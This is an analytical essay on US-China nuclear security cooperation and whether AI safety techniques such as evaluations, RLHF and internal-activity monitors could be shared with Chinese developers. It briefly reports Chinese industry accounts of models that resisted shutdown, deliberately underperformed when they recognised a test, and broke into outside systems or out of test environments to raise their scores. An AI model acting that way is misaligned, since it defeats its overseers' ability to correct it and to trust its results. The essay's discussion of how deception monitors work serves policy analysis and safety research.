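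China's overall score for protecting weapons-usable material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) has barely changed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries out of 100. China scored 64 in 2014, when Beijing Review (2014) reported that it ranked 20th, and 65 in both 2018 and 2020. It scored 64 in 2023 and 65 in 2026, when it ranked 15th of 22 countries, according to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026). The editions do not measure exactly the same things, since the index added cybersecurity only in 2016, so a one-point difference means nothing.

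The detailed scores for 2020 are more useful beside what Hui Zhang had reported four years earlier.

| Subject | What Hui Zhang reported in 2016 | NTI's score for China in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection on site | Modern gates and alarms, but no national minimum threat and no mock attacks at working sites | 100 |
| Control and accounting | Unexplained losses in the test of the pilot reprocessing plant | 90 |
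| Security culture | Guards switching off detectors, operators hiding faults | 75 |
| Cybersecurity | No rules written for nuclear sites, and no check when licensing them | 63 |
| Preventing insider threats | Senior nuclear officials jailed for bribery, though none for dealing in nuclear material | 45 |

Something may have improved in those four years, but NTI (2020) recorded no change since 2018 in any of these scores, or in those for transport and armed response. China received a perfect mark for physical protection even though guards there had recently been switching off detectors, so NTI was probably scoring mostly the country's rules. It has little choice, because there are no internationally agreed numerical measures of performance (NTI 2023).

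Chinese experts had a different complaint about the index. Liu Chong, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Beijing Review that it gave credit for testing staff for drugs, which made sense in the United States but much less in China, where drug use was rarer. His point about drugs was fair, but a low mark for preventing insider threats is harder to dismiss because the head of China's largest state nuclear company went to prison for corruption.

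In its 2026 edition, NTI found that of the eight countries that reprocess used fuel, including China, only Japan requires staff to attend programmes on recognising insider threats. China is also not among the fourteen countries that require operators to assess their security culture. It is no longer among those without basic rules against cyberattacks, so that gap seems to have narrowed, at least in its written rules. The United States now scores 66, one point above China. It lost ten points, the largest fall NTI has ever recorded, partly because executive orders had weakened the independence of its nuclear regulator.

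### Results that someone could count

Some joint projects did leave results that outsiders could check, but the Center ran none of them. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese teams strengthened the protection of radioactive sources near the venues. These sources are materials used in medicine and industry that a terrorist could scatter with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Hecker reports that the teams improved 11 facilities at eight sites and removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. Pregenzer gives seven sites for the improvements, probably because the two counts were made at different dates.

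In September 2010 the two countries agreed to convert a small Chinese research reactor from highly enriched uranium, which can be made into a bomb, to a fuel that cannot. They finished in 2015, and China then helped with similar reactors it had supplied to other countries. In late 2018 an international team removed the highly enriched uranium from a research reactor in Nigeria because of fears that the armed group Boko Haram might get it, and China played a key part in moving and storing it, according to *Chinese Leadership in Nuclear Security* (2019), a University of Maryland study. With the uranium gone, preventing its theft from the reactor no longer depends on the guards there.

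Unlike training thousands of guards, these jobs had a clear end, and anyone on site could see whether a source or a fuel core was still there. The effect of training depends on what the guards do on quiet night shifts years later.

### The sites the Center did not reach

Most of China's weapons-usable material, and all of its nuclear weapons, belong to the military sector, whose laboratories have not formally taken part in cooperation with the United States since the 1990s. Hui Zhang described this problem in *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016), writing that the two countries had made remarkable progress "in every area except the one that arguably matters most".

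Some of the teaching may have reached military sites indirectly. The China Atomic Energy Authority regulates both the civilian and military sectors, and a few people from the weapons laboratories reportedly came to joint workshops. Hecker says in one passage that Americans are not sure how much the military sites adopted, because they lost their direct contacts after 1999. In another, he says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. That is a likely route, but he gives no evidence from a military site, so it is safer to treat the effect there as uncertain.

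China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), states that the country's nuclear weapons "have never had any safety or security problems". That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a government that had lost something would have every reason to make the same claim.

In the same years, after American cooperation ended, China rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern laboratory with its own graduate school, powerful computers and large experimental machines. Hecker now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing them. The academy had help from Russian laboratories and from Chinese scientists trained in the West, but China found know-how for the work its government cared about most without an American assistance programme. The government could presumably have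 done the same for guards and locks at military sites, and may have done so.

### Why China took part

Chinese leaders were not worried about nuclear terrorism at first. When Hecker raised it in 2004, his Chinese colleagues answered that it was not a problem in China. It took him several visits and a series of workshops, with accounts of the September 2001 attacks and of material that the Soviet Union had left behind in Kazakhstan, to convince them to do more before the Olympics. Learning about the danger gave them a reason to act. For a threat that few have seen, know-how and incentives are hard to separate, because an official who has never thought about how a theft might happen will feel little pressure to prevent one.

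China later suffered terrorist attacks, including one at Kunming railway station in March 2014 that killed 29 civilians. Hui Zhang thinks terrorists might one day attack a nuclear site. In 2016 many Chinese experts still doubted this, and a significant number of senior people in the industry thought the existing system was good enough because it had worked for fifty years.

His interviews point to other motives. Chinese experts told him that a major one was the need to keep promises made to other countries. Officials also wanted to improve China's image and its relations with Washington, where nuclear terrorism was a top priority. The summits created deadlines, because every two years China's leader needed something to announce to other national leaders, and the Center and the research reactor both served that purpose.

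Pressure from inside the country was much weaker. After an air crash, relatives demand answers, passengers switch airlines and ministers lose their posts. Known thefts of bomb material are rare. By 2015 the IAEA had recorded 16 cases worldwide of stolen or lost plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A government can also keep a small theft secret, and the site's manager has the strongest reason to help, so officials are unlikely to lose their posts over one. The industry did have one commercial reason to take care, because a nuclear attack anywhere could turn the public and investors against nuclear power, as Fukushima had threatened to do.

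The summits ended in 2016, the month after the Center opened, leaving China with more teaching capacity than ever but no next summit to prepare for. If know-how had been the main thing missing, security rules should have improved faster after 2016. If promises to other leaders had been driving the work, progress should have slowed. China's scores for security measures did not change between 2018 and 2020, which favours the second explanation. NTI also found that fewer countries improved their scores after 2018, and attributed this partly to the end of the summits. But regulations take years to write, and an index of regulations doesn't measure whether guards have learned to do their jobs better.

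### After official contacts lapsed

China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center still runs the Center of Excellence, which still trains people from across the region despite the break in official engagement that NTI described in 2026. Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it extremely hard to build something similar today.

China's funding probably explains much of this. China paid to build and run the center, so it could hold a course without an American signature. The FAA's courses, by contrast, had been interrupted by the liability dispute. A host country that pays most of the costs from the beginning is more likely to keep a center open when relations worsen, and has a stronger claim to decide what it teaches.

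On 28 and 29 July 2026, Chinese and American experts met at the Center for the latest in a series of unofficial talks that began in 2018. NTI organised them with the State Nuclear Security Technology Center and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. One subject was AI. Participants discussed using AI models to test more realistic attack scenarios and to track material, especially in transit. They worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and staff trusting a model too much, and agreed that people must stay involved in every decision that AI supports at a nuclear site.

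They also discussed small reactors that factories could mass-produce. Thorpe reports that the group expected these to need extra protection, which would cancel much of the saving from mass production. Both delegations wanted to strengthen the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which its members will review in 2027, and insisted that armies should never attack civilian nuclear sites.

Chinese specialists were therefore discussing new problems with the Americans as colleagues, ten years after the Center opened and more than forty after Keepin's first visit. This is good evidence that the expertise has lasted among the people who attend such meetings, but there is much less evidence that it has lasted among the guards and accountants at the plants. NTI's reports on the meeting give no figures for how many people the Center has trained, where they work now or whether they still use what they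 learned.

### What the nuclear security case supports

China lacked know-how in civilian nuclear security, and the Americans supplied a useful part of it. Hecker saw Chinese sites in the early 1990s, and by his account practice at the China Institute of Atomic Energy changed dramatically over some forty later visits. No one has offered a better explanation than American teaching for how China acquired its first safeguards specialists. The case that foreign teaching helped is stronger here than it is for airlines, whose pilots were still crashing after years of American courses.

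The case for the Center itself is weaker because it opened after most of the spending and workshops. It will probably help by training successors to the people who learned directly from the Americans, so that their skills are not lost when they retire. That is worth having, but it will take another decade to become evident, and then only if someone outside China can see the results.

Incentives had more influence on timing. The Olympics, the summits and the wish for better relations with Washington each led to work being done by a certain date. None of them influenced individual guards the way the threat of losing routes influenced airline managers. The Atomic Energy Law is a partial exception. China passed it nine years after the last summit, so some domestic purpose must have kept the effort going.

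China could settle much of the remaining doubt without revealing anything useful to thieves. It could invite the IAEA back to Fangjiashan and publish how many of the 2017 recommendations it had carried out. It could also require mock attacks at working plants and report each year how many sites had to correct a weakness. Outsiders would still not see how military sites are guarded. They can say only that the guards of China's plutonium may have learned something from those at its power stations.

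## Which safety knowledge can be handed to a rival

American laboratories taught Chinese specialists to account for plutonium and place sensors along fences, but the American government refused to help China put locks on its nuclear weapons.

These locks, known as permissive action links, keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The soldiers guarding the weapon receive the code only when their superiors authorise the weapon's use, so a thief or a rogue officer would have a weapon that doesn't work. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. The first ones were little more than combination locks. Later versions take longer codes, shut down after several wrong attempts and are built so deep into the warhead's electronics that anyone trying to bypass them would probably ruin the weapon.

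A lock on an enemy's warhead also protects the people the warhead could kill, so in the early 1960s the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the locks in December 1962.

### The request from Lop Nur

About twenty years later, Chinese weapons scientists asked for the same help. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos until 1979, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, according to Hecker. He went as a private citizen. By his own account, he told his hosts very little about American weapons, but he took their request for permissive action links back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

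The legal objection to sharing warhead locks with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to give anyone nuclear weapons, or control over them, and to help countries without such weapons acquire them. A lock is not a weapon, and China, which tested a bomb in 1964, already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. But no official had much to gain from a safer Chinese warhead, and anyone who approved the help could have taken the blame for a leak.

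In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues reviewed for the Department of Energy what they knew of Chinese warheads. They concluded that China had designed the warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", meaning that an accidental explosion at any one point in the conventional explosive cannot set off a significant nuclear blast. They also did not yet seem to use the less sensitive explosives that make such accidents rarer. Hecker's group thought Russia might already have helped China with locks.

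Chinese scientists told Hecker that year that they wanted to work with the Americans on weapons safety, and that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make safety improvements before a test ban took effect. China reported that it had successfully used the less sensitive explosives in a July 1996 test. The Clinton administration also turned down a Chinese request for the locks, because it thought explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads.

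### Simple devices and complex ones

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of the technology explains why Washington helped Moscow with the locks but not Beijing.

A country can explain a simple weapon lock without revealing anything about any warhead. A competent engineer learns most of what he needs from being told to put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code somewhere else. Later locks are part of the warhead, so advice on fitting one depends on how that warhead works. Much of this advice is tacit knowledge, and engineers from the two countries have to work together for months to pass it on. Their questions and answers may reveal details of both countries' weapons. Ding argues that such help is possible only when the scientists already know and trust each other.

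| Recipient | What it needed | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Little | The United States shared it |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex systems for keeping warheads safe and secure | Close, after the two sides measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 | The laboratories worked together for years |
| China, 1990s | Locks for modern warheads | New and tightly controlled | The United States refused, and contact ended in 1999 |
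| Pakistan, after 2001 | Locks for its warheads | Very little | The United States helped to guard sites but did not supply the locks |

Ding writes that the Americans shared only the concept with the Soviets, whereas Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the Americans shared basic designs. The difference matters because an official can explain a concept in a speech, but has to check a design for what else it would reveal.

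Political risk is another possible explanation, but two cases count against it. A president who helps an enemy with its nuclear weapons invites attacks at home, and the spying scandal that ended contact with China in 1999 showed how damaging these can be. Yet the United States helped the Soviet Union within a year or so of the Berlin and Cuban crises, when relations were worse than they ever were with China in the 1990s. It also refused Agnew's hosts only about three years after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, a step both took partly to balance Soviet power.

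The other rival explanation is the risk of encouraging nuclear weapons. This fits Pakistan, which built its weapons outside the treaty. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall danger. The explanation fits China poorly, because China already had nuclear weapons for decades.

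Ding's explanation fits all four cases better than either rival explanation, but four cases are few, and trust between scientists tends to collapse when political relations do. The Lop Nur request also fits his theory awkwardly, because the idea of the lock had been public for almost two decades. Either the Chinese scientists wanted the more complex version, as his theory implies, or officials refused without considering how little they would have had to reveal.

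### Four risks in helping a rival with AI

AI researchers in the two countries know each other far better than weapons scientists ever did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Companies have built ties too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 researchers there introduced a network design that advanced AI worldwide.

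This contact makes it easier to pass on safety knowledge, including the tacit part, and harder to control what goes with it. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a country that works with a rival on technical AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the work, and so narrow its lead.
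- It could expose other secrets. For example, estimating the damage an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a power grid may require describing the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use.

They then consider four areas of research.

| Area | Examples | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Better suited to cooperation |
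| Shared protocols | Company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | Governments and companies bend the standards in their own favour | Better suited to cooperation |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computing clusters | The same tools and computing power speed up ordinary AI development | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | The tests reveal secrets or show a rival how to improve its models | Harder |

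They add that countries should not necessarily avoid the harder areas. Risk varies by technique within each area. For example, general testing software carries little risk even though it belongs to infrastructure. In evaluations, testing whether a model spreads false or biased claims reveals much less than testing its hacking skills.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation, which limits how useful their ranking is. Shared protocols rank well because they record what all parties already know, but that also means the parties learn little from them. Chinese regulators copied American airline rules almost word for word, but took longer to learn how to apply them. A country that shares only what is safe to share may leave out most of the knowledge the recipient lacks.

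### The case for sharing procedures

RAND, an American research institute, considers protocols for managing risk and reporting incidents "the safer bet". It also suggests discussing lessons from setting up AI safety institutes and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern. China's AI regulations already required incident reporting, so the United States might learn something in return.

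RAND also notes that, with nuclear locks, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made later cooperation possible, while a lack of contact held back help to China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. It therefore recommends that American and Chinese specialists start meeting now, even if they discuss nothing sensitive.

It objects to sharing more technical methods partly because they could encourage risk-taking. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a government with more controllable AI may put it in weapons or power stations sooner. Suppose a developer gives an AI system *n* tasks, each with a chance *p* of causing a serious accident, so the expected number of accidents is *n* × *p*. A technique that cuts *p* by 25% reduces expected accidents unless the developer assigns at least a third more tasks, since 1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.33. If the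 technique cuts *p* by only 5%, about 5% more tasks would cancel the gain.

Safety improvements can outweigh the added risk from greater use. Chinese airlines carried far more passengers after the early 1990s, and deaths still fell steeply. But a regulator was limiting the airlines' growth, and there may be no one limiting where a developer uses a more reliable model.

Refusing to share safety techniques may only delay Chinese researchers, who would probably discover most of them on their own. RAND accepts this but argues that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That argument is strongest for techniques that also make models much more capable. Withholding a technique that does little besides make a model safer would prolong the risk by months and gain almost nothing.

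### Sharing an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with software that gives them to a model and scores the results. Suppose an American laboratory has 200 tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in practice programs.

Testing software is the easy part to share. Britain's AI Safety Institute has released Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation has released Project Moonshot. Both are general testing platforms that a Chinese developer can use without asking permission.

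Interpreting the results takes more skill. A model that solves 10% of the tasks may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Experienced testers know what to try before accepting a low score. They also check whether the model saw the tasks during training, which would inflate its score.

The spillover comes from both the tasks and the testers' skill. A developer could have a model attempt each task thousands of times and train it on the attempts that the software marks as successful, which would teach the model to hack. The methods testers use to get a model's best performance also improve the model for ordinary users. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products.

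The laboratory could share the software, the marking procedures and its advice on avoiding misleading scores, but keep the 200 tasks to itself. Researchers have shown in early trials that a model can be tested in a secure environment that keeps the questions private. If that works on a larger scale, a Chinese developer could learn its model's score without receiving the questions, which it could use to raise the score.

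### Sharing a published training method

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. If people choose refusals over instructions for making a bomb, the first model learns to refuse such requests.

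Anyone can read how to do reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues at Peking University published *Safe RLHF*, which describes a version of the method that trains separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Less technical ideas spread just as easily. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI risk in January 2026, a popular Chinese technology account summarised it the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

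Some of the skill in training models on human judgments stays with the people who do the work. They have to write clear instructions for the judges and notice when a model has learned to give flattering answers instead of correct ones. Chinese developers who train models this way every day have their own experience with these problems, so American advice would probably add little.

The spillover is large because the method also teaches a model to follow instructions, which makes it much more useful. RAND points out that a developer could use the method to instil Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as a commitment to freedom. But the method is already published and this spillover has already happened, so refusing to discuss it protects nothing. Sharing it again would not make Chinese models noticeably safer either. A collection of difficult cases where trained models still give dangerous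 answers might be more useful to share, though it would also need checking for anything an attacker could use.

### Sharing a monitor of a model's internal activity

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers as it works. Researchers can record these numbers while a model is being honest and while it is lying, then look for a pattern that separates the two. In a simple monitor, each number *a* has a weight *w*, and the monitor adds up the products:

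score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a chosen threshold. The formula is in any introductory machine learning textbook, and the developer's skill lies in choosing the training examples and deciding how to respond to alarms. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so staff who treat every alarm as an emergency will soon stop paying attention.

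A monitor's weights work only for the model they came from, because another model arranges its internal numbers differently. The monitor has to fit the system it protects, like a modern lock on a warhead. An American engineer can freely explain the idea to a Chinese developer, but would need access to the developer's model to help fit a monitor to it.

But for AI, that access is often available. Nearly all Chinese models are open source (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*), so anyone can download them. American researchers could build a monitor for a Chinese model and publish it without revealing anything about their own models, whereas American weapons scientists could not have tested a lock on a Chinese warhead in their own labs. The same openness limits the benefit, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the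 monitor.

A laboratory could share a finished monitor with less risk than the full research behind it, because the research is more likely to help a rival improve its models in ways unrelated to safety. RAND notes that studies of how models work internally have in a few cases led to new designs that need less computing power. These designs are no safer, and they are especially valuable to Chinese developers because the United States restricts their access to advanced chips. Bucknall and colleagues also think that cooperating on ways to test monitoring systems avoids much of the danger of testing the models directly.

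### Proposals and objections in 2026

After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, several American researchers proposed that it should include safety methods. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, offered a rule for choosing them in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He suggested that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He would begin with ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. If sharing the details seemed too risky, officials could discuss only their general approach to testing.

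The rule is sensible, but no one can measure either percentage reliably. A laboratory would have to estimate both before sharing anything, and supporters and opponents of cooperation would probably give different numbers.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, proposed regular exchanges on testing, on alignment (getting models to do what their users intend) and on "red teaming", in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They would keep American models and chip exports off the agenda. Like Sheehan, they do not want either side to offer safety measures in return for concessions. They also want both sides to send technical experts, which matters because engineers cannot pass tacit knowledge to diplomats. At the last official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts but the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the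 discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

In September the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing. An opinion piece in China Daily went further, calling for joint red teaming of advanced models and arguing that such work requires technical competence but no trust. That is true of published tools, but joint tests on an unreleased model would require more trust because its owner would have to let a rival look for its weaknesses. Ding's nuclear cases suggest that trust matters most in this kind of exchange.

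Others in the United States worry more about China catching up. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* describes a policy paper in which Anthropic warned that a smaller American lead could bring AI-powered mass surveillance and make AI safety harder to monitor. In July Anthropic added that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. By RAND's reasoning, a lead that small makes any spillover more harmful. But Anthropic also wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and Chinese developers could not pass good tests without knowing how to run them.

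Supporters of cooperation reply that a Chinese accident would hurt Americans too. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world economy as COVID did. The same reasoning led the United States to share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, though sharing AI techniques is harder to justify because their spillover is larger.

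Recipients may also distrust the technology they are offered. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. He was writing about who should control AI, but a developer who thinks this way may also distrust a free safety tool. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws in it, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools, would help reduce that distrust.

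Experts are building the kind of contact that Ding and RAND consider necessary. Researchers from the American Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare rules for advanced AI (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*). In October, Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*).

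### What Boeing had to gain

Boeing's free courses for Chinese airlines protected its own future sales. Westinghouse likewise had an interest in the safety of the Chinese reactors built to its design. American AI laboratories have no comparable reason to help, because they compete with Chinese developers for customers and could lose business if Chinese models became more reliable. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese companies copying their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

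The American companies closest to Boeing's position are chip makers such as Nvidia, which would like to sell more to Chinese developers. But they don't have most of the techniques for testing and training models safely, and American export controls limit what they can sell.

Rivalry can hold back cooperation even between American laboratories. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same city find that difficult, they are unlikely to offer such help to a Chinese competitor unless a government asks them to or pays for it, as the American government did for much of the aviation training.

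## What would give Chinese AI developers a reason to use shared techniques

If American laboratories shared their safety techniques, Chinese developers would still have to choose to use them. Testing a model takes skilled staff and scarce computing power, and it delays a release while competitors cut their prices. Chinese airlines faced similar burdens in the 1990s, and pressure from regulators, partners and foreign governments helped persuade them to accept them. The table compares those pressures with their nearest equivalents for Chinese AI in late 2026.

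| Pressure on airlines | Nearest equivalent in Chinese AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The CAAC could ground an airline or stop its growth | The internet regulator reviews AI services before their public launch | The review is mostly about content |
| Outside auditors checked each airline | A state institute tests models | Companies volunteer, and most published results carry no names |
| IATA expelled airlines that failed its audit | 17 companies have signed safety commitments | Any sign that someone checks them |
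| The FAA's rating affected flights to the United States | Chinese developers earn more and more of their money abroad | A link between market access and safety |
| Partners and passengers left airlines that crashed | Foreign customers may judge Chinese models as a group | A common loss when one company fails |
| Airlines made staff report errors | China has a standard for AI incidents and plans an alert channel with the United States | An agreed list of what to report |

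### What the regulator checks

China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Under interim rules from 2023, a company has to assess the security of a public generative AI service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. The Cyberspace Administration can therefore delay a product's release, much as the CAAC could delay an airline's new aircraft.

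Chinese regulators look mostly for forbidden content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified control over politically sensitive material as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, heard much the same at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. People close to the regulators told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Officials gave little attention to people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and the leading developers generally treated safety as complying with the rules.

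The rules require less of developers on other dangers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who heads an AI governance institute, said in an interview that China's regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red teaming. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter. A developer could follow these rules without testing whether its model would try to break out of a test environment.

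The aviation history has no case of a strong domestic incentive without foreign teachers, but China's content rules come close to one. No American programme trained Chinese developers to keep chatbots off forbidden political subjects. They did it because the regulator required it, although they call the rules a burden. They did rely on published training methods that foreigners had helped to invent, and blocking a subject is easier than finding out whether a model is hiding what it can do. Still, Chinese companies evidently can develop a testing practice when a release depends on it.

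### Frameworks and draft laws

Chinese officials have also written about AI risks beyond content. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework each September. The 2025 edition, Version 2.0, warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. It recommended keeping dangerous material out of training data and building in "circuit breakers" for emergencies. It also graded risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

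TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, citing industry reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Its preface raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. Research institutes and companies helped to draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so some developers have at least discussed these dangers with officials.

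The frameworks are guidance, but parts of them can quickly become rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some have since taken effect, including standards for labelling AI-generated content, which again concern information more than accidents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed into new binding law and keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

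Version 3.0 also gives development and safety equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Yang Yuanyuan could make airlines grow more slowly until they had enough trained pilots, but an AI regulator that follows the framework would find it hard to slow a successful developer in the same way.

Officials' career incentives may matter more than what Xi Jinping says about AI risk. Xi told the Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, quotes the line in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina describes this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, but is unsure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. Graylin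 and colleagues report that the government judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A bad enough accident could threaten stability, but none of the four measures rewards an official for delaying a risky model.

An AI law could give regulators more power. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. Scholars have written their own drafts, and a group from Nanjing University released the third in April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as a short statement of principles from which more detailed rules could follow. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two earlier drafts, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous systems.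 Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers do not all agree that the country needs a comprehensive law now.

China also lacks an independent body that could do the technical work for such a regulator. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest. It runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. Because it trains large models itself, it would also be judging its own competitors, a conflict of interest much like the CAAC's when it ran the airlines.

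Beijing will probably use stronger powers when it sees a strategic reason. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. China had new AI export controls by late October, though an issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that they would not end the release of open models. A government that can control which models leave the country could also require them to be tested first, if it wanted to.

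### Fifteen models, mostly without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute under the industry ministry, has gone furthest in testing other organisations' models. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

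The details CAICT published that November are worrying. *AI Safety in China* reports that people without expert skills could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. If each attempt had the same independent 32.7% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about an 86% chance of getting working code. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

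ChinAI notes that CAICT left the names off most of its results, so customers usually can't tell whose model did badly. Ding's argument for keeping nuclear plants' results private is weaker for open models, because anyone can download and test them without the company's help, even if the company refuses to take part in CAICT's tests. Concordia AI already runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models.

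CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. A certificate could become useful, as IATA's registry did, if customers started asking for it. For now, a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to register.

The tests also reflect what CAICT thinks is urgent. Its November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, though the harm would be very severe. The report came before the escapes from test environments that TC260 described in 2026, so CAICT may rank the danger higher now.

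### Seventeen signatures

Seventeen companies have signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. CAICT is central to such commitments and recruits companies for its tests through China's AI industry alliance, which is therefore the closest equivalent to IATA in Chinese AI.

IATA enforced its standards with audits and expulsions. There is no public sign that anyone has checked whether the 17 companies kept their commitments, or that any of them has faced consequences for breaking one.

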